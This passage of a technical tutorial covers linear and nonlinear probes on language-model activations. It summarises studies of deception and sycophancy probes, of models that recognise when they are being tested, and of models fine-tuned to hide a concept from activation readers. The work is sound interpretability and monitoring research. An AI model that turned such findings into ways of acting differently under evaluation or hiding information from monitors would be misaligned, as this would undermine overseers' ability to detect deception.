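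Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is reasonable to measure, but they knew of hardly any attempt to define it rigorously. Their own results depend on how easily a probe can extract the information. A BERT vector determines which word it belongs to, so it contains at least as much information about the tag as the word alone. Yet for Turkish, the best BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the tag, while a probe on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence, left only 0.23. They trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the best, but the training set was too small for the BERT probe to find all the information about the tag.

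Linear readability is also a natural measure for transformers because their attention and feed-forward modules begin by multiplying the normalised activation by matrices. A concept that a weighted sum can read is therefore available to the next module in one step, although the module may not use it.

The choice of probe therefore depends on its purpose. For an alarm that flags dangerous requests, the right probe is the one that works best on new data. A restricted probe, or a comparison of several probes, is more useful for studying how the model organises information.

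### Measuring ease in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily labels can be extracted from activations by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. A sender who has the activations and their labels would send the labels, in as few bits as possible, to a receiver who has only the activations. If a pattern in the activations predicts the labels, the two can use it to shorten the message, and they can start doing so earlier if the pattern can be learned from a few examples.

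The online code is the simpler of their two methods. Both sides agree on a type of probe and divide the data into progressively larger portions. Labels in the first portion take log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both sides then train a probe on that portion and use its probabilities to encode the next. They retrain on everything sent so far after each portion, until all the labels have been sent. The description length is the total number of bits used.

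The following numbers are invented to illustrate the method. A researcher has 400 examples, 200 in each of two classes, and compares activations from two layers.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, total | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | nothing | 1.0 | 25 | 1.0 | 25 |
| 26–50 | 25 examples | 0.6 | 15 | 1.2 | 30 |
| 51–100 | 50 | 0.4 | 20 | 0.9 | 45 |
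| 101–200 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.3 | 60 |
| All | | | **150** | | **210** |

Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 400 bits. The two layers do equally well once the probe has 200 examples, so comparing only the final probes would show no difference. But encoding the labels takes 60 fewer bits with layer A than with layer B, because layer A's probes learn faster. Layer B's first probe uses more than one bit per label, which is worse than guessing, because it gives high probability to wrong labels.

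The calculation for layer 8 takes a few lines of Python. `X` and `y` should be in random order, but variants of the same story should stay together in one portion.

```python
from sklearn.metrics import log_loss

probe = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(),
                      LogisticRegression(C=0.01, max_iter=2000))
cuts = [25, 50, 100, 200, 400]
bits = cuts[0]                       # two classes: 1 bit per label
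for a, b in zip(cuts, cuts[1:]):
    probe.fit(X[:a, 8], y[:a])
    p = probe.predict_proba(X[a:b, 8])
    bits += log_loss(y[a:b], p, labels=[0, 1],
                     normalize=False) / np.log(2)
```

This probe omits the class weights used earlier, because they distort the probabilities when one class is rare.

Voita and Titov tried the method on Hewitt and Liang's data, using a neural network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the network was more accurate on the random control tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Description length gave a more sensible ranking, with 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, because the network could memorise the random tags but needed far more examples. Description length also ranked ELMo's layers in the same order for all five random seeds, while accuracy sometimes swapped the top two.

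Description length still depends on the type of probe chosen, and it doesn't show what the probe has learned. A question-mark detector, for example, would have a very short description length because a handful of examples is enough to learn it.

### A concept that a linear probe can't read

The simplest concept that defeats a linear probe is "one or the other but not both", known as XOR. Suppose a model stores two yes-or-no features, a and b, along separate directions, so that the activation is just (a, b). XOR is 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). For any linear score s,

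s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = s(1, 0) + s(0, 1),

because both sides equal w₁ + w₂ + 2b₀, where b₀ is the probe's constant. A correct probe would need two negative scores on the left and two positive ones on the right, which is impossible. If the four combinations are equally common, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights, although separate linear probes read a and b perfectly.

Adding the term (a − b)² solves the problem, because it is 1 when the features differ and 0 when they match. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) adds such terms to a linear probe. The second-order version contains squared projections λ(h·u)², where the direction u and the weight λ are learned during training. In detecting harmful prompts, the accuracy of polynomial probes was up to 10% higher than that of a linear probe, but only for certain models and categories of harm.

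A linear probe can sometimes read XOR from a real model, because a network can compute it and store the result along a third direction. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites Marks's observation that such directions are common. One explanation proposed in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* is that they are a by-product of some other useful computation.

These directions can mislead a probe trained to read a. If b is 0 in every training example, a and XOR have identical labels, and the probe could learn either. On new data with b = 1, they give opposite answers. In the small network studied in *Compressed Computation*, the squared weights needed to read XOR add up to about 267, compared with 46 for the simple feature. An L2 penalty therefore favors the simple feature.

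### Concepts that lie on a curve

Days of the week pose a different problem. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange them in a circle in calendar order. Suppose a researcher numbers the days from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday) and fits one linear score to these numbers. On a perfect circle with evenly spaced days, the best fit gives

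| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

If a model's activations arrange the days of the week in a circle, a linear probe that predicts each day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, would place Monday later than Wednesday, because it has to fit a cycle onto a straight line. Its score would be mediocre even though the activations identify every day exactly.

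Engels and colleagues instead trained a circular probe, which predicts two numbers for day α:

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Each of the two numbers comes from an ordinary linear score, and together they give an angle, which identifies the day. The representation is linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane, but it needs two dimensions. A researcher should therefore check whether a better choice of targets solves the problem before trying a neural network.

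The same holds for arithmetic. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared possible shapes for digits, sums and related quantities in three language models. In all 338 comparisons with strong evidence for one shape, that shape was either a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the value) or a torus (which combines two circles). Before any preprocessing, the mean activations for different values varied more than expected by chance in 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept. The median probe used nine directions, so a probe with only one could have missed much of the structure.

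The days of the week can lie on a circle without the positions between them having a meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day slightly towards its neighbours, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with clock times. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

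The activations did contain the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. A researcher who looked for the hour only in that plane would find very little and might conclude that the model had discarded it.

### What a gain from a small neural network shows

The usual flexible probe is a neural network with one hidden layer. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* uses one with 50 hidden units:

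y = softmax(W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the network treat different regions of the activation space differently. Two ReLU units can compute the XOR of a and b, as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). With 2,048 coordinates and a single output, a 50-unit probe has 102,501 adjustable numbers, compared with 2,049 for a linear probe.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trains linear and neural-network probes on the same activations and compares them to infer whether a property is encoded linearly or nonlinearly. A clear gain from the neural-network probe shows that the activations contain information about the label that the linear probe didn't extract, but it doesn't show that the model has combined that information into the concept. In the XOR example, the model stores only a and b, and the probe combines them.

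In a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes did poorly at reading whether a square held a black or a white piece, while flexible neural-network probes succeeded. Neel Nanda then found that linear probes worked well with the labels "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move. A piece is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "theirs" and white is to move, so colour is an XOR of ownership and turn. The flexible probes' success hinted that the black and white labels didn't match how the model stored the board.

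Before interpreting a neural network probe's gain over a linear probe, a researcher should tune both with equal care and test them on the same held-out groups. The researcher should also train the neural network with several random seeds, since its training problem is not convex and the result can depend on the seed. Training both probes on averaged token embeddings is a useful control. If the neural network's gain is as large there, the extra score probably comes from the relation between words and labels rather than from anything the layers computed.

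### Attention probes

An attention probe is flexible in a different way, because it learns which tokens to read. EleutherAI, an open AI research group, describes a version that, with one attention unit (head) and one output, computes

score = Σₜ aₜ (v·hₜ), where a = softmax over t of (q·hₜ + m·t)

The vector v measures the concept at each token, q determines which tokens matter, and m shifts weight towards early or late positions. The probe averages all tokens if q and m are zero, and uses only the last token if m is very large.

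For example, if three tokens have v·h = −1, 3 and −1, their average is 0.33. If q·h is 0, 2 and 0, and m is zero, the weights are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, and the score rises to 2.15. In a long prompt with one important word, averaging would dilute the signal much more.

EleutherAI tested such probes on two small Gemma models. On one collection of datasets, averaging over tokens usually beat reading the last token, while on another the last token was better. A probe with eight heads mostly beat averaging on the first collection but was not clearly better than the last-token probe on the second. A gain over both simple methods suggests that the useful token varies from prompt to prompt. The researcher can check this by finding which tokens receive the most weight and training an ordinary linear probe on those tokens.

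Attention probes need activations for every token, so it is best to record only a few layers.

### Finding the cause of a low score

A low score has several possible causes, and most of them have nothing to do with whether the model represents the concept.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer | Train a probe on every layer | The score rises at another layer |
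| Wrong token | Try other positions, an average and an attention probe | The score rises at another position |
| Too few examples | Train on 25%, 50% and 100% of the data | The score is still climbing at 100% |
| Poor labels | Have two people relabel 100 examples | They often disagree with the labels or each other |
| Nonlinear coding | Try other targets, then a small neural network | One of them clearly beats the linear probe |
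| Absence | Run all the checks above and plant an artificial signal | Only the planted signal is detectable |

The search over layers and positions belongs inside the nested selection described earlier.

Wrong labels limit the score a probe can reach. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random and the classes are equally common, a probe that reads the true concept perfectly will have an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.8. Correcting only the test labels would reveal the probe's true performance. Errors in the training labels also make the concept harder to learn, especially for a neural network with 100,000 weights trained on a few hundred examples. If such a network fails, that is only weak evidence that the language model doesn't encode the concept nonlinearly.

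To plant a signal, the researcher adds a small vector to the recorded activations of all positive examples and runs the whole procedure again. If the vector moves the class means one standard deviation apart along some direction, a probe that finds that direction can reach about 69% accuracy, assuming no other signal helps. If the procedure still scores 50%, it would also have missed a real signal of that size. Repeating the test with larger vectors shows how strong a concept's signal must be for the procedure to detect it with this dataset.

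Uncertainty matters for low scores as much as for high ones. An accuracy of 55% on 100 independent test examples has a 95% interval from about 45% to 65%, so the result is consistent with either chance or a modest real effect.

Another way of reading the same activations may also succeed. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to hide a concept. In some settings, linear probes identified the concept almost perfectly, although the logit lens, which applies the model's output head to the activations, didn't rank the concept's word highly. The probes may partly have detected other traces of the fine-tuning, but a researcher using only the logit lens would have missed those too.

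In some cases, it is possible to prove that an activation lacks certain information. It can't contain information about later words in the text, or about a random event that happens after the prompt, beyond what can be predicted from the earlier text. But if the preceding text determines a property, then by Pimentel's argument the information is almost certainly present and the probe failed to extract it. No finite set of probes can rule out a more complicated function that would succeed. A result at one position also doesn't settle whether the information is present at others. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, read only the final "=" of each problem, so a concept they couldn't decode there might still be readable at the digits.

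Researchers should therefore state which conditions a null result covers. They could report, for example, that linear probes and 50-unit networks trained on 400 examples didn't exceed an AUROC of 0.55 at the last token of any layer, and that the same procedure detected a planted difference of one standard deviation.

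## When the probe has learned something that merely accompanies the concept

A high score needs as much scrutiny as a low one. In the invented example about dangerous requests, the probe that detected question marks passed its test because the researcher had collected the test requests the same way as the training requests.

A **confound** is a property that varies with the concept in the dataset and could explain the probe's score. Common confounds are topic, format, length, negation and prompt wording. A grouped split exposes a confound only if it changes from one group to the next.

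### Truth probes and the word "not"

This problem appeared early in research on truth probes. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained small neural networks to predict from hidden activations whether a statement was true. They tested each network on a topic missing from its training data, and average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, then showed that such probes fail on negated statements, a failure that Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, call elementary. Marks and Tegmark took this failure as a sign that the probes might track features that only correlate with truth in the training data.

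Suppose a probe meant to detect truth detects only whether the things a sentence mentions belong together. It correctly labels "Paris is the capital of France" true and "Rome is the capital of France" false. It gives the same labels when "not" is added to each sentence, and both are then wrong. Testing the probe on held-out topics doesn't reveal this problem if the statements on every topic are affirmative.

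Marks and Tegmark responded by collecting statements together with their opposites, such as "larger than" and "smaller than". Probes trained on both kinds transferred better to other datasets. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions in the activations:

activation ≈ m + t·g + t·p·q

Here m is an average activation, t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g marks truth in both kinds of sentence. The direction q marks the product t·p, which is 1 when the things in the sentence belong together. This product is the XOR feature from the previous section in another notation. In affirmative sentences t·p equals t, so training a probe only on those sentences can't separate g from q.

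With the invented values g = (1, 0), q = (0, 1.5) and m = 0, a difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative sentences has weights proportional to (1, 1.5). Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences cancels q, so the weights are proportional to (1, 0).

| Statement | Activation | Score, trained on affirmative only | Score, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
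| False, affirmative | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | −1 |

The first probe separates affirmative statements perfectly and gets every negated one wrong. The second puts true and false affirmative statements closer together, so it might look worse on an affirmative test set. Balancing negation removes only this one confound, and a probe trained this way could still depend on sentence length or topic.

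### What later tests of transfer found

Hallucination probes, which predict whether a model's answer to a factual question is wrong, are similar to truth probes. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, trained them on three question sets: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions from the web). Gemma 3 4B answered every question ten times, and they kept only the questions it got right every time or never. They tested each probe on all three sets. The table gives the AUROC.

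| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

All six transfers beat chance, so the probes found something the datasets share. But the BioASQ probe, which had by far the best score on its own data, transferred worst. Perhaps the biomedical questions contain a strong clue that the others lack, though Cavus and colleagues did not test this. Someone choosing a probe for general use by its score on its own dataset would have picked the wrong one.

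The decision threshold transferred even worse than the ranking. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the BioASQ probe had a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than chance. The NQ-Open probe ranked BioASQ answers well, with an AUROC of 0.809, but its balanced accuracy there was only 54%. A researcher who wanted to use either probe as an alarm in a new domain would need labelled examples from that domain to reset the threshold.

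A probe can also transfer well because several datasets share a confound. The questions a model never gets right probably mention more obscure people and things than the ones it always gets right. A probe that detects only how familiar a name is could therefore transfer across all three sets.

Bajwa and Poesio trained deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B with pairs of conversations in which the assistant begins to state the same true fact. Only the system prompt (the instructions before the conversation) differs, describing the assistant as either honest or deceptive. They kept the system prompt's tokens out of the probe's input because those tokens contain the label. Attention can still carry information about the word "deceptive" into the reply, so a good score on more pairs of this kind would be weak evidence that the probe had learned to detect deception. They therefore based their conclusions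 on other datasets. One has 27 scenarios in which the question and answer stay the same, and only the situation described beforehand determines whether the answer is a lie.

Their results are also a reason to try more than one type of probe. Logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes situations better, while the difference in means detected sycophancy better.

### One dataset per class

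Researchers often take each class from a different dataset, which perfectly confounds the class with its source. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately to test what a probe would learn. They took 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks and labelled them by the type of reasoning the benchmark is meant to test: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction (applying rules), ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from cases) and αNLI for abduction (finding the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40 in Qwen3-14B, a linear probe identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy.

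The three benchmarks also differ in format and subject. αNLI questions have two possible answers and the others have four, while ARC questions are about school science. Accuracy remained almost perfect when only the two benchmarks with four answers were compared, so the number of answers was not the only clue. Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to predict each activation from its source, the number of answers and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. Accuracy on the remainder fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing.

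Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe detected format and not reasoning. Their regression can't establish that the probe didn't detect reasoning, because the source and the label are the same variable. Predicting activations from the source gives each class's mean, and subtracting that prediction leaves every class with a mean of zero. When all class means are equal, the weights that minimise the logistic regression loss are w = 0, so the probe can only guess. The accuracy would have collapsed even if the model had a perfect representation of reasoning type. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may remove genuine signal.

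Their 100% score is still not evidence for separate kinds of reasoning, since a probe that only recognised which benchmark each example came from would score the same. Subtraction can help when a confound overlaps only partly with the label, but if the two coincide completely, the researcher needs new data, such as different types of reasoning within one benchmark.

### Crossing format with context

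A **crossed design** includes every combination of the concept and the confound. Devbunova (2026) used one in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* to study *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers usually train probes for it on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid format, often with lettered answers, so Devbunova added casual text from a test dataset and user requests rewritten as benchmark questions. She matched the lengths of the original benchmark questions and ordinary requests, and recorded activations at the last token in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24.

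| Prompts | Context | Format | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from MuTual dialogues | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests from ShareGPT | Deployment | Casual | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ShareGPT requests, rewritten | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe's predictions tracked the format almost perfectly. When the user requests were rewritten in a formal academic tone, but without the structure of a benchmark question, the probe still classified nearly all of them as deployment. It evidently responded to layout rather than formality.

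Another confound remains despite the apparent success in the last column. Both sets of deployment prompts come from ShareGPT, but the evaluation prompts don't, so the probe could have learned to recognise the topics ShareGPT users ask about, which rewriting doesn't remove. The MuTual result also suggests this. MuTual is a test of dialogue comprehension, but the opening line of a dialogue, without the question that follows it, gives a reader little reason to suspect a test. A probe that classifies all of these lines as "evaluation" may well be detecting their source. Devbunova describes this part of the data as an approximation.

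A model may also use format to judge whether it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their answers. Models with fewer than 5 billion parameters cited the format or artificial-looking details in over 90% of their reasoning, compared with about 60% for models near 12 billion. A judge model sorted these explanations, which may not describe how the models decided. If they do, a rewritten user request could fool both a small model and the probe. Format would then be a confound if the probe's label is whether the prompt is actually a test, but a probe for what the model believes should respond to format.

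### Thirty-six ways to say "this is a test"

Even with no change in format or source, the wording of the training prompts can decide a result. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a common way of comparing evaluation awareness across models. The researcher computes a difference-in-means direction from prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. The score is how well this direction separates a second set of prompts at the best layer:

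score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

The score ranges from 0 to 0.5. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that it rises with model size, while Manek (2026) found that it falls.

Noël wrote six introductions that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use. He paired each test introduction with each ordinary-use introduction, which gave 36 pairs, and kept the task text the same throughout. For each of four Qwen2.5 models, he computed a direction from each pair and scored it on 400 prompts from an existing dataset. The rows below all use the test introduction that tells the model human supervisors are watching its conduct, and they differ only in the ordinary-use introduction. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the model's size.

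| Framing for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to choose the first framing would report that larger models are more aware of being tested, and one who chose the third would report the opposite. Across the 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative, and both published correlations fell within the range of these 36.

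Four models are very few for a correlation, so the signs could have been noise. To check, Noël split the 400 prompts into random halves and computed each pair's slope (the change in score with model size) on both. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78, which corresponds to 0.87 for the full set. The slopes are therefore largely reproducible for these four models, but this check cannot show that another four models would give the same slopes.

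The directions also depended on the framing. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two directions computed from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Directions from different pairs still have something in common, because random directions in a space with 2,048 coordinates rarely have a cosine above 0.05. A single task was enough to recover a pair's direction with a cosine of 0.99, so adding more tasks to one pair only refines the estimate of the direction for that wording.

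**Where the variance comes from.** Noël divided the variance of the scores among its sources with a method from psychological testing called generalizability theory. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of it. Much of the rest came from framings that ranked the models differently, which no overall correction for an "easy" or "hard" framing can remove. The method also estimates how reliably a study can compare models if it uses k framings and n blocks of test prompts:

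reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × framing)/k + V(model × prompts)/n + V(rest)/(kn)]

Each V is a variance, and a reliability of 1 means that the comparison reflects only stable differences between models. Reliability was 0.018 with one framing and one block. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, because more prompts don't reduce the framing term. Unlimited framings, with the existing prompts, would raise it to 0.541. The conventional threshold for good reliability is 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine framings would reach it if models differ as much as the published scores suggest, but that no number of framings would be enough with the differences he measured in the Qwen2.5 models.

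He also wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fit the published description but differed in technical details, such as which layers to include and whether to drop blank tokens before averaging. When he added these choices to the design, they accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

**Directions without the concept.** To find out how much of a published score needs any information about evaluation, Noël used the data Manek had released. It has 204 questions, each with two activations, aᵢ and bᵢ, for opposite answers. The usual direction and the scrambled control are

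d = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The random signs remove any consistent difference between "test" and "not a test" and keep everything else. For four models and two versions of the prompt, the scrambled directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. In two of the eight cases they scored higher than the real direction.

Scrambled directions can get a respectable score because the two classes in the scoring set differ in so many ways. The "test" prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, and word counts alone separate them with an AUROC of 0.993. Almost any direction therefore separates them a little, and taking the best of 24 to 36 layers while ignoring the sign raises the score further. The proper baseline is the average score of the scrambled directions, because 0.5 is too easy to beat.

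**Limits of the result.** The 0.8% figure comes from four models of one family. In two other families, the model's share was 3.2% (Qwen3) and 13.1% (OLMo-2). Some framings still gave negative correlations in both families, but most gave positive ones (67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2). Noël designed the 12 introductions himself, and other researchers' introductions may vary less. He could apply only part of his correction to the 15 models of Chaudhary and colleagues, and their correlation fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. The study covers one kind of direction and one way of scoring it. It doesn't show that models fail to represent being tested, and a probe trained on many wordings might do much better.

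### Old text and new text

Dates can be a confound too. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to determine from activations whether a model had seen a text during training, which would help detect benchmark questions that leaked into the training data. A popular test set, WikiMIA, labels Wikipedia text from before a model's training cutoff as "seen" and later text as "unseen", so the two groups describe different events. A classifier separated them with a balanced accuracy of 86% from the text alone, using surface features such as character sequences and length.

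Probes on two small Pythia models also separated the WikiMIA groups. Braun did not count this as evidence of memory, because nothing in the data distinguishes memory from a change of topic. He then compared the training and held-back parts of the Pile, Pythia's training collection. On these texts the surface classifier scored 49% to 52%, so the groups were well matched, and he found no sign of memory in any of four comparisons.

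Braun's best data came from a model whose developers had inserted a random selection of questions from a benchmark into its training data. Random selection is better than matching because it also balances properties nobody has thought of. One of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075, but this was for questions the model had seen 7 times, not for those it had seen 50 times. That test involved subtracting an estimated baseline, and when Braun included the uncertainty of the estimate, the p-value rose to 0.07. These results don't prove that models lack a signal for familiar text, but the clearest positive results came from the dataset in which the text of the two groups differed most.

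### Neurons that stand in for one another

Correlated coordinates can mislead in another way when researchers use *sparse* probes to find where a model stores a concept. Sparse probes give most coordinates a weight of exactly zero. They replace the L2 penalty with an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights.

If two neurons always have the same activation x, their contribution to the score is w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x, so only the sum of their weights affects the predictions.

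| Weights (w₁, w₂) | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |

The L2 penalty is smallest when the neurons share the weight equally. The L1 penalty is the same however the weight is split, so when the neurons are nearly identical, small chance differences in the training sample determine which one gets it.

Cavus and colleagues trained sparse hallucination probes, which selected 10 of the 348,160 feed-forward neurons in Gemma 3 4B for TriviaQA, 8 for BioASQ and 4 for NQ-Open. An earlier study had called such units "hallucination neurons". But 19 of the 22 had a correlation above 0.7, in absolute value, with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. When the researchers drew new training samples, the neurons common to two selections made up on average only 45% to 69% of those in either. Ranking the neurons with an L2 penalty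 instead gave lists that shared at most a quarter of their entries with the sparse selection, and none for NQ-Open.

The selection is arbitrary only among neurons that behave alike. The TriviaQA and BioASQ probes had four neurons in common, whereas random picks from 348,160 neurons would almost never overlap. The probes apparently selected representatives from groups of related neurons. A researcher can report that a few neurons are enough to predict wrong answers, but calling them *the* neurons for hallucination requires more evidence. Fitting the probe on several resampled training sets takes little time and shows which neurons are selected consistently.

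### Breaking the link between the concept and its companions

To fix this, the researcher first lists what else the probe could have learned, before seeing any scores. It helps to ask how someone who didn't understand the concept could still sort the examples correctly. For dangerous requests, they might go by topic, punctuation, length, negation, source or the wording of the system prompt. Reading 50 examples from each class side by side often reveals a few more possibilities.

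The next step is to break the correlation between the rival properties and the label. The researcher controls some properties, such as format or the system prompt, and the simplest method is to assign these at random, independently of the label. With 400 examples, this typically leaves a chance correlation of about 1/√400 = 0.05. Topic and length belong to the text itself, so the researcher has to find or write examples for the missing combinations of property and label, such as harmless questions about explosives and dangerous requests about cooking.

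Five yes-or-no rival features and the label make 64 combinations, so a dataset of 400 spread evenly across them has about six examples of each. Covering every combination is rarely necessary. It is more important that each rival feature is equally common in both classes, and that the same is true of each combination of any two features that might act together.

A crossed test set also shows what a probe responds to. The code below compares a probe's scores on positive and negative examples, with and without one rival property. `y` contains the labels, `rival` is 1 where the property is present, and `scores` contains the probe's scores on held-out examples.

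```python
from itertools import product
from sklearn.metrics import roc_auc_score

for r_pos, r_neg in product([0, 1], repeat=2):
    keep = (((y == 1) & (rival == r_pos)) |
            ((y == 0) & (rival == r_neg)))
    print(r_pos, r_neg, roc_auc_score(y[keep], scores[keep]))
```

If the rival is a final question mark, an ideal probe for danger and a pure question-mark detector would give these AUROCs:

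| Dangerous requests end in | Harmless requests end in | Ideal probe | Question-mark detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question mark | Full stop | 1 | 1 |
| Question mark | Question mark | 1 | 0.5 |
| Full stop | Full stop | 1 | 0.5 |
| Full stop | Question mark | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary test set consists mostly of examples from the first row, which can't distinguish the two. The last row is the most informative. Real probes usually fall between the two columns, which means they respond to both properties. Adding the missing combinations to the training data often helps, as it did with negated statements.

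Bajwa and Poesio built a similar check into their sycophancy data. A probe for sycophancy could succeed just by detecting agreement. In 29% of their negative examples, the assistant agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that has learned only agreement gets those examples wrong.

After crossing, the researcher should hold out whole domains and wordings, preferably both in the same test. If the training set contains medical and legal requests under four system prompts, the best test uses chemistry requests under a fifth system prompt. A table with one row per training domain and one column per test domain, like the one for hallucination probes, is more useful than an average because it shows which transfers fail.

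Finally, the results for every wording belong in the report, including the ones that didn't work. Noël recommends this, together with the scores of scrambled directions and a full account of the technical choices. It takes less computation than it might seem. His 36 directions need only 12 sets of recordings, because each direction subtracts one of six means from another of six. With the means stored in `E` and `D`, each of shape (6, layers, coordinates), three lines compute all the directions and their cosines at one layer:

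```python
dirs = (E[:, None, layer] - D[None, :, layer]).reshape(36, -1)
unit = dirs / np.linalg.norm(dirs, axis=1, keepdims=True)
cosines = unit @ unit.T
```

Directions that share a framing resemble each other for that reason alone, so the fairest cosines come from pairs that don't share one. Because of this overlap, 36 directions are not 36 independent measurements. When Noël treated them as independent, the estimated reliability of his full design rose from 0.26 to 0.63.

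## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe that still works after changes of topic, format and wording has probably found the concept, but its score doesn't show that the model uses the concept. The residual stream carries information for many possible predictions, and later layers may ignore some of it. For example, a linear probe on BERT can tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed this information from the last layer, and BERT still predicted words as well as before.

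Testing for use requires an **intervention**, a deliberate change to activations during the forward pass. Grammatical number is a convenient example. A model should continue "The keys to the old cabinet" with "are" and "The key to the old cabinet" with "is". The difference between the two logits,

M = logit("are") − logit("is"),

should be positive for the first prompt and negative for the second. If the model uses what a number probe reads, erasing it should bring the two values of M closer together, and pushing an activation towards "plural" should raise M. Neither edit should affect what the model says about the capital of France.

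### Four kinds of intervention

**Removing a direction.** Dividing the probe's weights by their length gives a unit vector û = w/‖w‖. The simplest edit subtracts the activation's projection onto it:

h′ = h − (û·h)û

This sets the coordinate along û to zero, which may be an unusual value. If singular prompts score about 43 along û and plural ones about 47, the edit moves every activation by about 45, although the classes are only 4 apart. It is gentler to set the coordinate to its average, using the mean activation μ:

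h′ = h − (û·(h − μ))û

Every prompt now scores 45. If M changes as expected, the model needs something along this direction.

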